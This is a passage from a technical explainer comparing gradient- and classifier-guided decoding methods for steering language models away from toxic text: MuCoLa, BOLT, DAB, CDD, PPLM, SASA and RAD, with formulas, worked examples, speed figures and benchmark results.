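Minimizing the energy would lead to a few very probable drafts, but a user who asks for 25 continuations wants 25 different ones. MuCoLa therefore uses Langevin dynamics, a method from physics that combines steps down the gradient with random noise. At each iteration, the program updates every vector e in the draft:

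e ← nearest entry to ( e − η ∇ₑE + √(2ηv) z )

Here η is the step size, z is a vector of normally distributed random numbers, and v is the noise level. The gradient moves the draft towards lower energy, and the noise moves it out of places where every small change raises the energy but a better draft lies further away. The last operation replaces the result with the closest token embedding in the table.

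The noise level starts at 5.0 and falls by about 4.5% per iteration, reaching 0.5 after 50 iterations and 0.05 after 100, where it stays for the remaining 150. The noise is strong enough at first to replace tokens almost freely, but as it falls, the gradient dominates and the draft settles into readable text. Kumar and colleagues followed earlier work on image generation, which recommends starting with a noise level close to the largest distance between any two input vectors and ending near 0.

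The noise is also the main source of variety. On 100 prompts, Kumar and colleagues started some drafts from random tokens, some from zeros and some from the language model's most likely continuation. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.82 with random tokens and 0.81 with either of the other starting points.

The final noise level affects how closely the samples follow the language model's distribution. In textbook Langevin dynamics, which has no replacement step, a process with constant noise level v visits each draft with a frequency proportional to exp(−E / v). Once the penalty has disappeared, setting v to 1 gives the language model's own distribution. Setting v to 0.05 makes the frequency proportional to the twentieth power of the model's probability, so a draft twice as probable as another would turn up about a million times as often. The process doesn't run long enough to become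 that selective, but it leans towards the most probable text.

The replacement step also changes the distribution. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that, on a toy language model, MuCoLa's sampler can come close to the intended distribution but doesn't match it at any step size.

Longer drafts became repetitive, as happens in other searches for very probable text. Kumar and colleagues generated 50 tokens with a constraint on positive sentiment, using a classifier trained on movie reviews. Perplexity was 15.3, compared with 36.3 for unsteered GPT-2, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.92 to 0.68. One output, from a version trained on Yelp reviews, contains "the people were the most kind, the people were the most just". The constraint may have contributed to the repetition, because praise has a limited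 vocabulary. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding a constraint against repetition.

### Why every step returns to a real token

Kumar and colleagues first tried the method without replacing vectors with real token embeddings, and most of the low-energy drafts were garbled.

The embedding table contains about 50,000 points in a space of 1,280 dimensions, and both models have learned only from those points. Their outputs for vectors in between are largely arbitrary. An optimizer that can move anywhere in the space will find vectors that have a high probability under the language model and a low toxicity score from the classifier but don't correspond to any text. Converting these vectors to the nearest tokens then produces a text that neither model has scored. Moving each vector to the nearest embedding in the table at every iteration ensures that both models always score actual tokens.

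This makes the search less smooth. If the table had only two entries, at 0 and 1 on a line, a step from 0 to 0.4 would lead back to 0, and so would the next one, because progress doesn't accumulate between iterations. The step has to be long enough to cross the midpoint, so MuCoLa gradually increases the step size over 40 iterations whenever the draft stops changing. Long steps are less reliable because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change. A jump from one token to another isn't tiny, so a replacement that should lower the energy may raise it.

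Returning to real tokens does not rule out nonsense either. The models in the 2021 method also received only real tokens, yet in early experiments the method often satisfied the constraints quickly by producing disfluent sentences. Kumar, Malmi and colleagues therefore started with a loose threshold and tightened it gradually, so that the draft became fluent before the constraint took effect. For fluency, MuCoLa relies on the language model's term in the energy function and on the slow growth of λ.

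Fluent text can also get a good score because of a classifier's errors. When Liu, Khalifa and Wang ran MuCoLa with a sentiment constraint, the classifier used for steering labeled 93% of the outputs as having the intended sentiment, while an independent classifier labeled 87% that way. Some gap is normal between two imperfect classifiers, but the optimizer searches for text that the steering classifier accepts. For toxicity, this means that a draft the steering classifier scores at 0.01 is probably more likely to be toxic than an ordinary comment with the same score.

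### What happens when the search fails

MuCoLa usually stops in one of two ways. If the draft satisfies the constraint and no longer changes even as the step size grows, MuCoLa returns it. If the draft is still changing after 250 iterations, MuCoLa returns the most probable of the drafts that appeared at least five times. If no draft appeared that often, it starts again from new random tokens.

If the restarts also fail, the program returns a continuation from nucleus sampling (p = 0.96), whether or not it satisfies the constraint. Kumar and colleagues chose this fallback so that the user never receives a half-finished draft. MuCoLa therefore doesn't guarantee that even its own classifier will put the probability of toxicity below 0.01.

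The effect on toxicity scores depends on how often the program uses the fallback. If the fallback produced one continuation in ten, each set of 25 would contain two or three unsteered texts. With about 3% of unsteered texts toxic, about 7% of prompts would get at least one toxic continuation from the fallback alone. A program that must not produce toxic text could return nothing instead, or filter the fallback's output.

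Failures should be most common when the constraint calls for text to which the language model assigns low probability. Kumar and colleagues created this conflict by asking MuCoLa for text with a positive sentiment that contained a word typical of negative text, or the reverse, and it failed about 90% of the time. Their toxicity test used only non-toxic prompts, which rarely create this conflict. Abusive prompts might do so far more often.

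### The cost in memory and time

Smaller drafts use less memory, which allows longer texts. Using GPT2-Large and one classifier, Kumar and colleagues compared MuCoLa with a version that stores a number for every token in the vocabulary. On a 24 GB graphics card, MuCoLa handled 500 tokens, while the other version handled 20. On a 12 GB card, MuCoLa handled 200 tokens, while the other version ran out of memory even at 10.

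The size of the draft explains only part of this difference. A 50-token draft that stores a number for every vocabulary entry at each position takes up only about 10 megabytes, so most of the memory must go to intermediate results of the calculation, whose size depends on how the program is written. Liu, Khalifa and Wang ran COLD, a similar method with vocabulary-sized drafts, on batches of 20 texts with a single GPU, which suggests that the limits for the larger drafts aren't fundamental.

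Running time is the more serious obstacle. Each iteration runs both the language model and the classifier forwards, then backwards to compute the gradient. Ordinary generation of 20 tokens takes 20 forward runs of the language model alone, while MuCoLa may need 250 iterations for the same text, which roughly matches the 15- to 20-fold slowdown.

Liu, Khalifa and Wang measured MuCoLa at 0.80 tokens per second on the sentiment task. At that rate, a 20-token continuation takes 25 seconds, and the standard toxicity test, with 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, would take one GPU about 72 days. Their own method, BOLT, which uses the same kind of classifier but generates text from left to right, produced 13.79 tokens per second, about 17 times as many. Larger batches and less precise arithmetic could speed MuCoLa up, as Kumar and colleagues point out, but each text would still require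 many passes through both models.

### Language models as classifiers

Building the classifier from the language model itself is a way to share the table without converting RoBERTa. Kumar and colleagues did this with GPT2-Large, which they turned into generative classifiers. A generative classifier is a language model that estimates how probable a text is under each label, such as positive or negative review. These classifiers start with GPT2-Large's tokenizer and embedding table, so freezing the table during fine-tuning is enough to keep it shared.

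With equally common labels, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label:

P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / (P(text | positive) + P(text | negative))

One version, modeled on GeDi, fine-tunes a single GPT2-Large on text preceded by the word "positive" or "negative". Another follows DExperts and uses a separate model for each label. A third describes the label in a prompt to the pretrained GPT2-Large, with no further training. All three require the text to be more probable under the desired label than under the other.

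The argument for generative classifiers is robustness. An ordinary classifier can base its decision on a few telling words and ignore the rest, which makes it easier for an optimizer to mislead. A generative classifier has to assign a probability to every word. Kumar and colleagues compared the two kinds on positive sentiment, with 300 outputs of 20 tokens per setting. An independent classifier trained on 15 datasets judged the results:

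| Constraint | Training data | Rated positive | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 61% | 38.6 | 0.90 |
| One RoBERTa classifier | movie reviews | 88% | 27.9 | 0.81 |
| Two RoBERTa classifiers | movie and Yelp reviews | 96% | 28.9 | 0.77 |
| One GPT2-Large, as in GeDi | movie reviews | 93% | 45.6 | 0.74 |
| Two GPT2-Large models, as in DExperts | movie reviews | 94% | 32.2 | 0.78 |
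| GPT2-Large with a prompt | none | 93% | 53.0 | 0.82 |

All three generative versions steered more successfully than a single RoBERTa classifier, possibly because GPT2-Large has about six times as many parameters. Two RoBERTa classifiers trained on different data did at least as well as any of them, though together they have only a third as many parameters as one GPT2-Large. The combination may work because when one classifier misjudges a text, the other is less likely to make the same error. The differences among the top four settings are too small to rank them reliably on 300 outputs.

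The larger models also need more memory. With a generative classifier, MuCoLa no longer fit on the 12 GB card, even for 10 tokens.

For toxicity, Kumar and colleagues tested only the single RoBERTa classifier, with a threshold of 0.01. A generative constraint in the form they used would be much looser, because it accepts any text with a toxicity probability below 0.5. To match the 0.01 threshold, it would have to require text to be 99 times as probable under the non-toxic label as under the toxic one.

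## How did later methods use the classifier's gradient?

MuCoLa follows the classifier's gradient through continuous space, so it has to convert the result back to discrete tokens at every iteration. Later methods use similar classifiers but turn the gradient into new tokens in other ways. Some researchers also questioned whether MuCoLa samples from its target distribution.

### Are MuCoLa's outputs true samples?

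Kumar and colleagues describe MuCoLa's low-energy outputs as "true samples from the LM distribution". They reason that once a draft satisfies the constraint, the multiplier λ falls to 0 and only the language model's term remains in the energy. If the claim holds, the constraint removes toxic texts without changing the relative frequencies of other texts.

Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text*, explain why MuCoLa's samples can fail to follow the target distribution. MuCoLa's updates depend only on the slope of the energy at the token embeddings, not its value. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, and the energy is flat around both but 2.2 higher at one. The target distribution makes a text's probability proportional to exp(−energy), so the lower-energy token should appear nine times out of ten. But the slope is zero at both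 tokens, so only the noise moves the draft, and each token appears half the time.

The spacing of the embeddings causes a second error. In an example from Du and colleagues, "beer" has slang synonyms such as "booze" and "hooch" close by, while "water" has fewer neighbors. Even if "beer" and "water" are equally probable, a noisy step towards "beer" often ends up nearer to a synonym, so "beer" appears too rarely.

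Samplers usually correct such errors with an accept-or-reject step known as Metropolis–Hastings. The program proposes a new draft x′ and accepts it with probability

min(1, P(x′) q(x | x′) / (P(x) q(x′ | x)))

where P is the target probability and q is the probability of proposing one draft from the other. MuCoLa can't use this step because nobody can compute its q. That would require the exact share of the noise that falls in the region closest to each token, in a space with 1,280 dimensions for GPT2-Large. The approximation methods that Du and colleagues tried barely worked beyond 100.

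They avoid the problem by never leaving the vocabulary. Their sampler chooses the next draft directly from real tokens:

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇U(x) · (x′ − x) − d(x, x′) / 2α)

U is the energy, d is the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new embeddings, and α is the step size. The first term uses the gradient to estimate how much the energy would change. The second discourages distant replacements, for which that estimate is unreliable. The formula is equivalent to a separate softmax at each position, so q is easy to compute, which makes the accept-or-reject step possible. Once a sentence has formed, this sampler rarely changes more than one token at a time, so Du and colleagues switch to a variant that always proposes a new token at a single position.

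They tested the samplers on GPT-2 with no constraint. This directly tests the claim about true samples, because GPT-2 can generate true samples for comparison. Starting from 20 random tokens, both of their samplers quickly reached the average energy of GPT-2's own text. MuCoLa's energy fell at first but never got that low, so its texts remained less probable than true samples.

Du and colleagues' formula for MuCoLa keeps the noise constant. With the decreasing noise that Kumar and colleagues use, MuCoLa is biased towards the most probable texts, so the claim that it produces true samples is wrong in both cases.

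It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Du and colleagues ran a sentiment test with 120 texts of 15 tokens per method. An independent classifier judged that 96% of the texts from their combined sampler had the intended sentiment, compared with 66% for MuCoLa. Perplexity was 23.6 for their sampler, 85.7 for MuCoLa and 21.3 for unsteered GPT-2. But they ran MuCoLa with a fixed weight of 25 on the classifier instead of a threshold and an adjustable multiplier, so they did not test it as Kumar and colleagues designed it. They also ran all the samplers for 10,000 steps, 40 times MuCoLa's usual limit, and did not test toxicity. As they point out, a correct sampler doesn't necessarily produce better text, because a sampler's bias can happen to compensate for a flawed energy function.

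### BOLT: learning what to add to the logits

BOLT, by Liu, Khalifa and Wang, goes back to writing from left to right. At each position t of a text with L tokens, it adds a bias to the language model's logits:

adjusted logits = zₜ + (1 − t/L) bₜ

The biases bₜ start as small random numbers, so the first draft is close to what GPT2-Large would write by always choosing the most likely token. The classifier scores the finished draft, and its gradient shows how to change the biases to make the text less toxic. BOLT then updates the biases and writes a new draft. It stops when the toxicity probability is below 0.01, or after eight rounds.

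The classifier's gradient has to pass back through the choice of each token. Normally it would become zero there, because a tiny change in the logits doesn't change which one is highest. BOLT avoids this with the straight-through estimator, as did the 2021 method by Kumar, Malmi and colleagues. The estimator passes the gradient back as if the choice step weren't there, so the result is an approximation.

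The factor (1 − t/L) makes the bias weaker later in the text, because changes to early tokens affect everything that follows. Liu, Khalifa and Wang compared several schedules on 50-token texts. With falling weights, 80% of the texts had the intended sentiment, compared with 79% for constant weights and 72% for rising ones. Falling weights also gave a lower perplexity than constant ones (7.4 compared with 8.9).

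Left-to-right generation explains most of BOLT's speed. MuCoLa starts with random tokens and needs many iterations to produce readable text, while BOLT's first draft is already fluent. On the sentiment task, BOLT took 1.4 seconds to generate 20 tokens, while COLD would take about 10 seconds at the speed Liu, Khalifa and Wang report.

BOLT's text becomes less fluent when it needs many rounds of optimization. In a test that required each text to contain several given words, 4.5 on average, BOLT ran for up to 100 rounds and its perplexity rose to 34.6, compared with 25.9 for MuCoLa. Liu, Khalifa and Wang think the long optimization disrupted the language model's normal output. Harmless prompts should rarely require so many rounds, but abusive ones might.

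BOLT always chooses the token with the highest adjusted logit, so it doesn't produce true samples either. The 25 continuations of a prompt differ only because their biases start from different random numbers. Text generated this way tends to repeat itself, so BOLT lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The low perplexities reported for BOLT partly reflect its preference for likely tokens, since nucleus sampling would choose less likely ones more often.

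### DAB: sampling guide tokens

In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang argue that BOLT's biases change too gradually. They found that over 50 rounds, BOLT changed fewer and fewer tokens from one draft to the next, while its perplexity got worse. Their method, DAB, uses the gradient to pick whole tokens instead.

DAB first writes a draft from left to right, always taking the most likely token. It then represents each token in the draft as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token itself is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this vector by the classifier's embedding table gives the token's embedding, so the gradient for entry j is

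∂f/∂hⱼ = eⱼ · ∇ₑf

where h is the one-hot vector, eⱼ is the embedding of token j, and f is the classifier's score, which is higher for less toxic text. A single backward pass through the classifier therefore estimates the effect of putting any of the 50,257 tokens at any position. Testing every replacement in a 20-token draft directly would take about a million runs of the classifier. The estimates assume that the score changes in a straight line from one token to another, so they can be wrong.

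For each position, DAB then draws a guide token at random, favoring tokens with high gradient entries:

P(guide = j) ∝ exp(gⱼ (1 − hⱼ) / 0.1)

Here gⱼ is the gradient entry from the previous formula. The factor (1 − hⱼ) gives the current token a score of 0. DAB draws only from the 250 tokens that the language model ranks highest at that position.

DAB picks the guide tokens separately for each position, so they may not form a sentence and only influence the next draft. The program measures the squared distance between each token's embedding and the guide's, and scales these distances to match the overall size of the logits. It then multiplies them by a weight and subtracts them from the logits. The weight falls from 1.05 at the start of the text to nearly 0 at the end.

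Suppose the draft says "The new neighbor is stupid", and the only candidates for the last word are "stupid", "loud" and "friendly". Their logits are 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0. The gradient entries are 0.20 for "loud", 0.25 for "friendly" and 0 for "stupid", because it is the current token. Dividing these entries by 0.1 and applying the softmax gives the probabilities in the table. Say the program draws "friendly" as the guide, and the squared distances from it are 2 for "stupid" and 1 for "loud". The program multiplies these distances by 1.80 to match the size of the logits. The last three columns show the adjusted logits for three weights.

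| Token | Logit | Chance of being the guide | Squared distance from "friendly" | Weight 1.0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 3.0 | 5% | 2 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| loud | 2.5 | 36% | 1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| friendly | 1.0 | 59% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Near the beginning of a text, where the weight is about 1.0, DAB would produce "friendly". Halfway through, it would produce "loud", which is closer to the guide than "stupid" but more likely than "friendly". Near the end, "stupid" would remain, and only changing the earlier words could remove it.

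The distance penalty relies on tokens with similar embeddings having similar meanings. This is only roughly true, because opposites such as "kind" and "cruel" appear in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings. A hostile token may therefore receive only a small penalty even when the guide token is harmless.

DAB's formula for the guide tokens also simplifies the estimate of a replacement's effect. A strict estimate would subtract the current token's gradient entry from the new token's. DAB instead gives the current token a score of 0, which leaves the relative chances of the other candidates unchanged but distorts the chance of keeping the current token.

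In the toxicity experiments, DAB writes 20 drafts and returns the one with the best classifier score. It has no constraint threshold, so it may replace a harmless first draft with a later one that merely scores better. Choosing the best of 20 also favors drafts that the classifier wrongly scores as harmless.

DAB isn't an exact sampler either, although Pynadath and Zhang derive it from one. The exact sampler would alternate between drawing guide tokens that suit the draft and a draft that suits the guide tokens. DAB approximates the first draw with a single gradient step and no accept-or-reject test. Instead of drawing the draft, it picks the most likely tokens.

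### How much faster is DAB?

Pynadath and Zhang report that DAB generates 23.2 tokens per second on the sentiment task and BOLT generates 9.5. BOLT must trace the gradient back through the language model to update its biases, because each token depends on the biases at all earlier positions. DAB takes the gradient at the finished draft, so the gradient only has to pass back through the classifier. In a profile of the gradient computation, one common matrix operation ran 3,098 times for BOLT and 74 times for DAB. The 74 calls fit a single pass through RoBERTa-base, which has six such operations in each of its 12 layers and two more at the end.

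These speeds count the tokens in every draft, including discarded ones, so they can't be compared with the 13.79 tokens per second that Liu, Khalifa and Wang measured for BOLT. Pynadath and Zhang gave DAB about twice as many rounds as BOLT to make their total times similar, so DAB's higher speed doesn't mean it finishes a text in less than half the time. At the reported speeds, 20 DAB drafts of 20 tokens take 17 seconds, as do eight BOLT drafts of the same length. DAB can try more drafts in that time because its gradient takes less computation.

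### CDD: projecting a whole sentence

*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion language model rather than one that writes from left to right. In the toxicity experiments, the model starts with a row of mask symbols and fills them in over many steps. At each step, it gives probabilities for the tokens at all positions, so the most likely tokens form a complete provisional text that a classifier can score.

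Their method, CDD, adds a projection to this process. If the provisional text is too toxic, the program looks for the smallest change to the probabilities that makes the text acceptable. It measures the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

KL(x ‖ y) = Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ / yⱼ)

Here x holds the model's probabilities and y the changed ones. Suppose the model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.6, "loud" 0.3 and "friendly" 0.1, and the classifier would accept either of the last two. Moving probability from "stupid" to "loud" until both are at 0.45 gives a divergence of 0.05 between x and y. Moving it to "friendly" instead, until both are at 0.35, gives a divergence of 0.20. The projection therefore favors "loud", the acceptable word that the model already considered more likely.

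With a full vocabulary and a neural classifier, the program can't calculate the best change directly, so it follows a gradient. Picking the most likely token would block that gradient, as it does in BOLT. CDD instead gives the classifier a weighted mixture of tokens at each position, using a technique called Gumbel-softmax that adds random noise and concentrates most of the weight on one token. The program then minimizes

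KL(x ‖ y) + λv + (μ/2)v²

where v is the amount by which the toxicity score exceeds the threshold ε, or 0 if it doesn't. Both λ and μ grow until the text passes, up to a set limit for μ. Unlike in MuCoLa, the whole penalty disappears as soon as the text meets the threshold, because v is then 0.

The classifier is a version of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the diffusion model it steers. Cardei and colleagues fine-tuned it on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, taken from an earlier Jigsaw contest. They also use it to decide whether the finished texts are toxic, so when they report no violations, they mean that the search found texts this same classifier rates as non-toxic. In one of their experiments with molecules, by contrast, a separate program checked the results.

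The CDD paper also proves that the process approaches the permitted region, but the proof assumes that this region has a fairly regular shape. The set of texts that a neural network scores below a threshold may not have such a shape, so the evidence that CDD works for toxicity is experimental.

CDD is fast for most texts but extremely slow for a few. Cardei and colleagues timed it on texts of 1,024 tokens. Without a constraint, the diffusion model took 4.6 seconds on average. With the toxicity limit at 0.25, the median was 9.7 seconds and three-quarters of the texts took less than 12, but the average was 401. The slowest quarter must have averaged at least 26 minutes per text. With a limit of 0.75, the average was 64 seconds. These long searches may be acceptable for generating a dataset overnight, but a chatbot would need a time limit and a fallback for when it is reached.

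Cardei and colleagues say that CDD adds less overhead than the other steering methods they tested, but this is true only at the two looser limits. At the strictest limit, 0.25, CDD took an average of 87 times as long as its unconstrained diffusion model, while PPLM took 85 times as long as plain GPT-2. CDD still took less than half as long as PPLM because the diffusion model is faster than GPT-2.

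### What the classifier has to share with the language model

Each method gives the classifier the draft in a different form, and this determines how closely the two models have to match.

| Method | What the classifier receives | What it has to share | Classifier in the toxicity experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | token embeddings | the embedding table | RoBERTa with GPT2-Large's table |
| BOLT | one-hot vectors | the vocabulary | RoBERTa with GPT2-Large's table |
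| DAB | one-hot vectors | the vocabulary | RoBERTa with GPT2-Large's table |
| CDD | weighted mixtures of tokens | the vocabulary, or a mapping to it | GPT-Neo |

MuCoLa needs the language model and the classifier to share an embedding table because it changes the embeddings themselves, whereas BOLT and DAB only need both models to assign the same IDs to the same tokens. A one-hot vector can then select a row from the classifier's own embedding table, and the gradient would still give a score for every token. DAB's distance penalty uses only the language model's table, which the classifier does not use.

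Still, the classifiers for BOLT and DAB both use GPT2-Large's embedding table, according to the papers' appendices. Pynadath and Zhang describe a shared table as a requirement, but their formulas don't depend on it.

To steer several sizes of GPT-2, MuCoLa needs a separate classifier for each. BOLT and DAB should be able to steer all sizes with a single classifier based on the smallest GPT-2, though neither paper tested this.

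In theory, CDD needs only a score that changes smoothly with the token probabilities. In practice, the classifier must also accept mixtures of the diffusion model's tokens. GPT-Neo uses GPT-2's vocabulary, which makes this easy if the diffusion model uses it too. A classifier that splits words differently would need a matrix to translate between the vocabularies, which would lose information.

When a score has no gradient, Cardei and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it, as they did for a chemistry program that rates how hard a molecule is to make. The same approach could turn a moderation service that returns only a number into a constraint, but the language model would then be guided by the network's approximation of the service, including any errors in it.

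## How can the model's hidden states serve as the classifier?

MuCoLa, BOLT, DAB and CDD all steer with a separate classifier that processes the draft from scratch. But the language model has already computed hidden states for the same text to predict the next token. If these states separate toxic from non-toxic text, a very small classifier that takes them as input may be enough.

The language model's hidden states at "die" already differ between "I wish you would die" and "these batteries die quickly". Token embeddings alone wouldn't be enough to tell the two apart because they ignore context, so MuCoLa's classifier needs RoBERTa's 12 layers to do it.

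### PPLM: changing the stored activations

PPLM (Dathathri et al., 2019) was the forerunner of this approach. Its classifier, a linear discriminator, averages the hidden states over all positions and applies a single layer of weights. For GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, the classifier needs only about a thousand weights per attribute. The training texts for toxicity came from an earlier Jigsaw contest.

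At every position, each layer of the language model stores a key vector and a value vector. Later positions use the keys to weight the earlier positions, then take the weighted sum of the values. These stored vectors, written H, are the only way the earlier text can affect later predictions, and PPLM changes them.

Before choosing a token, PPLM averages the token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and runs this average through the model as a provisional next token. The classifier scores the result, and the gradient shows how to change H to improve the score:

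ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇ log P(non-toxic | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log P(non-toxic | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here ΔH is the total change so far, α is the step size, and the exponent γ controls how much the denominator evens out large and small gradients. After three to ten steps, the model predicts the next token again from the changed H.

On their own, these updates soon produce unnatural text that fools the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalise the divergence between the changed and original predictions. They also raise each token's changed probability to a power between 0.8 and 0.95 and multiply it by the original probability raised to one minus that power. With a power of 0.9, a token that the updates lift from 0.001 to 0.2 gets a probability of about 0.12 before rescaling.

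PPLM reduced toxicity most on the prompts that made GPT-2 most toxic. On trigger strings that other researchers had optimized to provoke racist output, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, it fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

An experiment on sentiment measured the effect of changing the activations separately from the effect of using the classifier to pick the best of several samples. Human raters judged whether each text had the intended sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

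| Method | Intended sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Picking the best sample | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Changing the activations | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Picking among sampled candidates worked as well as changing the activations and did not harm fluency. But on a task where the text had to cover a given topic, picking raised the success rate only from 11.1% to 15.8%, while changing the activations raised it to 46.9%. Picking needs good candidates, and few unsteered samples were on topic. Harmless continuations are usually plentiful, which favors methods that use the classifier only to choose between candidates.

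### SASA: a classifier computed from averages

Self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), by Ko and colleagues, steers a model with a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. It needs no gradient and leaves the activations unchanged.

To build the classifier, Ko and colleagues ran the two million Jigsaw comments through the language model and kept the hidden state at each comment's last token. For GPT2-Large, that is a vector h of 1,280 numbers. They then computed the average vector of the non-toxic comments, μ₁, and of the toxic ones, μ₂. They also computed a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies within a class and how the numbers vary together. The separating direction w and the midpoint b follow directly:

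w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) / 2  and  b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

A text counts as non-toxic if its margin, the signed distance from the boundary, is positive:

m = wᵀ(h − b) / ‖w‖

Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. It gives the best possible classifier if both classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same covariance. Real comments probably don't fit that description exactly, since threats, slurs and mild insults may form separate clusters. But the calculation is simple and involves no training loop. Switching to a different language model requires a new pass over the comments, because its hidden states will differ.

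Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (3, 2.2) for non-toxic comments and (1, 1) for toxic ones. Within each class, the first number has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 0.5, and they vary independently. Half the difference between the averages is (1, 0.6). Dividing each entry by its variance gives w = (0.5, 1.2), which has a length of 1.3. The midpoint between the averages is (2, 1.6).

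The averages differ more in the first number, but w gives more weight to the second, which is more informative because it varies less within each class. A text with the hidden state (3, 1) is 1.2 away from the non-toxic average and 2.0 away from the toxic one, so a rule based on distance alone would classify it as non-toxic. But its margin is (0.5 × 1 − 1.2 × 0.6) / 1.3 = −0.17, which puts it just on the toxic side.

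One weakness is that Ko and colleagues fitted the classifier only to complete comments, whose last token is often a punctuation mark, while most candidates for the next token are words. Fitting the same formula to hidden states from the middle of comments might help.

### From margins to probabilities

At each step, SASA appends every candidate token to the text in turn and computes the margin of the result. A softmax over the candidates' margins then gives scaled margins s, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The new probabilities p should favor tokens with high scaled margins but stay close to the model's original probabilities π. Ko and colleagues express this as maximizing

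Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ − (1/β) KL(p ‖ π)

The first term is the expected scaled margin. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities, which matters less as the steering strength β grows. To find the maximum, they set the derivative for each token to zero, with a multiplier ν that keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1:

sᵢ − (1/β)(ln(pᵢ/πᵢ) + 1) + ν = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives ln pᵢ = ln πᵢ + β sᵢ + a constant, which is the same as

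p = softmax(z + β s)

where z are the logits. SASA therefore multiplies each token's probability by exp(β s) and rescales.

The table returns to "The new neighbor is" and its three candidates, with hidden states from the two-dimensional example.

| Token | Logit | Original probability | Hidden state | Margin | Scaled margin | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 3.0 | 57% | (2, 0.3) | −1.20 | 0.07 | 16% | 1% |
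| loud | 2.5 | 35% | (3, 1) | −0.17 | 0.19 | 18% | 2% |
| friendly | 1.0 | 8% | (2, 2.9) | 1.20 | 0.74 | 65% | 97% |

Ko and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, but only for the objective above, which covers one token at a time. The proof would hold for any score in place of s, so it doesn't show that the margins measure toxicity correctly or that the finished text will be the best available.

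MIT's *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025), a news article about the method, explains that SASA encourages tokens on the non-toxic side of the boundary and penalises those on the toxic side. In the published formula, though, the position of the boundary has no effect, because moving it adds the same amount to every candidate's margin, which leaves the softmax unchanged. The rule compares the candidates only with each other, so it shifts probability towards the least toxic one even when all of them are harmless or all are toxic.

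The softmax also shrinks differences between the less favorable candidates, so in this example SASA mainly boosts the safest word. The margins of "stupid" and "loud" differ by 1.03, but their scaled margins differ by only 0.12. For "loud" and "friendly", the differences are 1.37 before scaling and 0.55 after.

Ko and colleagues report an example with a prompt that begins "I hate you" and ends "I wish you". The language model gave "die" a probability of 0.03, alongside 20 other candidates. "Die" had the most negative margin, and SASA cut its probability to 0.003. If its scaled margin was close to 0 and the other 20 candidates split the total scaled margin equally, at 0.05 each, a steering strength of about 47 would produce this tenfold drop, which is within the range of 10 to 500 that they tested.

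### RAD: a separate model with almost the same rule

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, had already used a rule of the same form:

p = softmax(z + β ρ)

RAD gets the score ρ from a separate reward model, which rates each candidate text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less toxic text. The reward model is GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with its token-prediction layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It was trained for five epochs on the Jigsaw comments, using the fractional toxicity scores as soft labels.

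Like FUDGE's classifier, the reward model learns from every prefix of a text. For a comment with l tokens and a true score r, the training loss is

L = Σₜ t (rₜ − r)² / (l(l + 1)/2)

where rₜ is the prediction after t tokens. In a four-token comment, the errors after each token have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Early errors count for less because the beginning of a comment reveals less about how it will end.

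GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change the results for earlier ones. RAD can store those results and process only the new candidates. For a 20-token continuation with 20 candidates per step, the reward model processes 400 tokens, compared with 4,200 if it reprocessed the continuation for each candidate.

Ko and colleagues say that RAD uses the same formula as SASA but without a theoretical justification. Their proof applies equally well to RAD's scores, so it gives no reason to prefer either method. However, RAD scores each candidate independently, while SASA's scaled margins must add up to 1, so the same β can have very different effects in the two methods. As a simplified example, suppose one of 20 candidates is clearly toxic and the others are equally harmless. If RAD gives the toxic token 0 and the rest 1, a β of 10 reduces the toxic token's probability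 relative to any other by a factor of about 22,000. If SASA gives it 0, the others get about 0.053 each, and the same β reduces its relative probability by a factor of only 1.7.

An advantage of RAD is that the same reward model can steer different language models. Deng and Raffel used theirs with LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters, although it worked less well than with GPT-2 Large. At a β of 100, the toxicity probability fell from 0.257 to 0.005 for GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.212 to 0.072 for LLaMA 7B. They suspect this is because LLaMA's tokenizer splits text differently from GPT-2's, which could distort the reward model's scores.

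SASA's results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. SASA uses only one tokenizer, yet at the highest steering strength its toxicity probability was 0.021 with Llama-2-7b, compared with 0.008 with GPT2-Large. Still, RAD and SASA are both easy to move between models. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* used only these two as decoding baselines beyond GPT-2, because the older methods relied on components built for GPT-2.

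### Why only the likeliest tokens get a score

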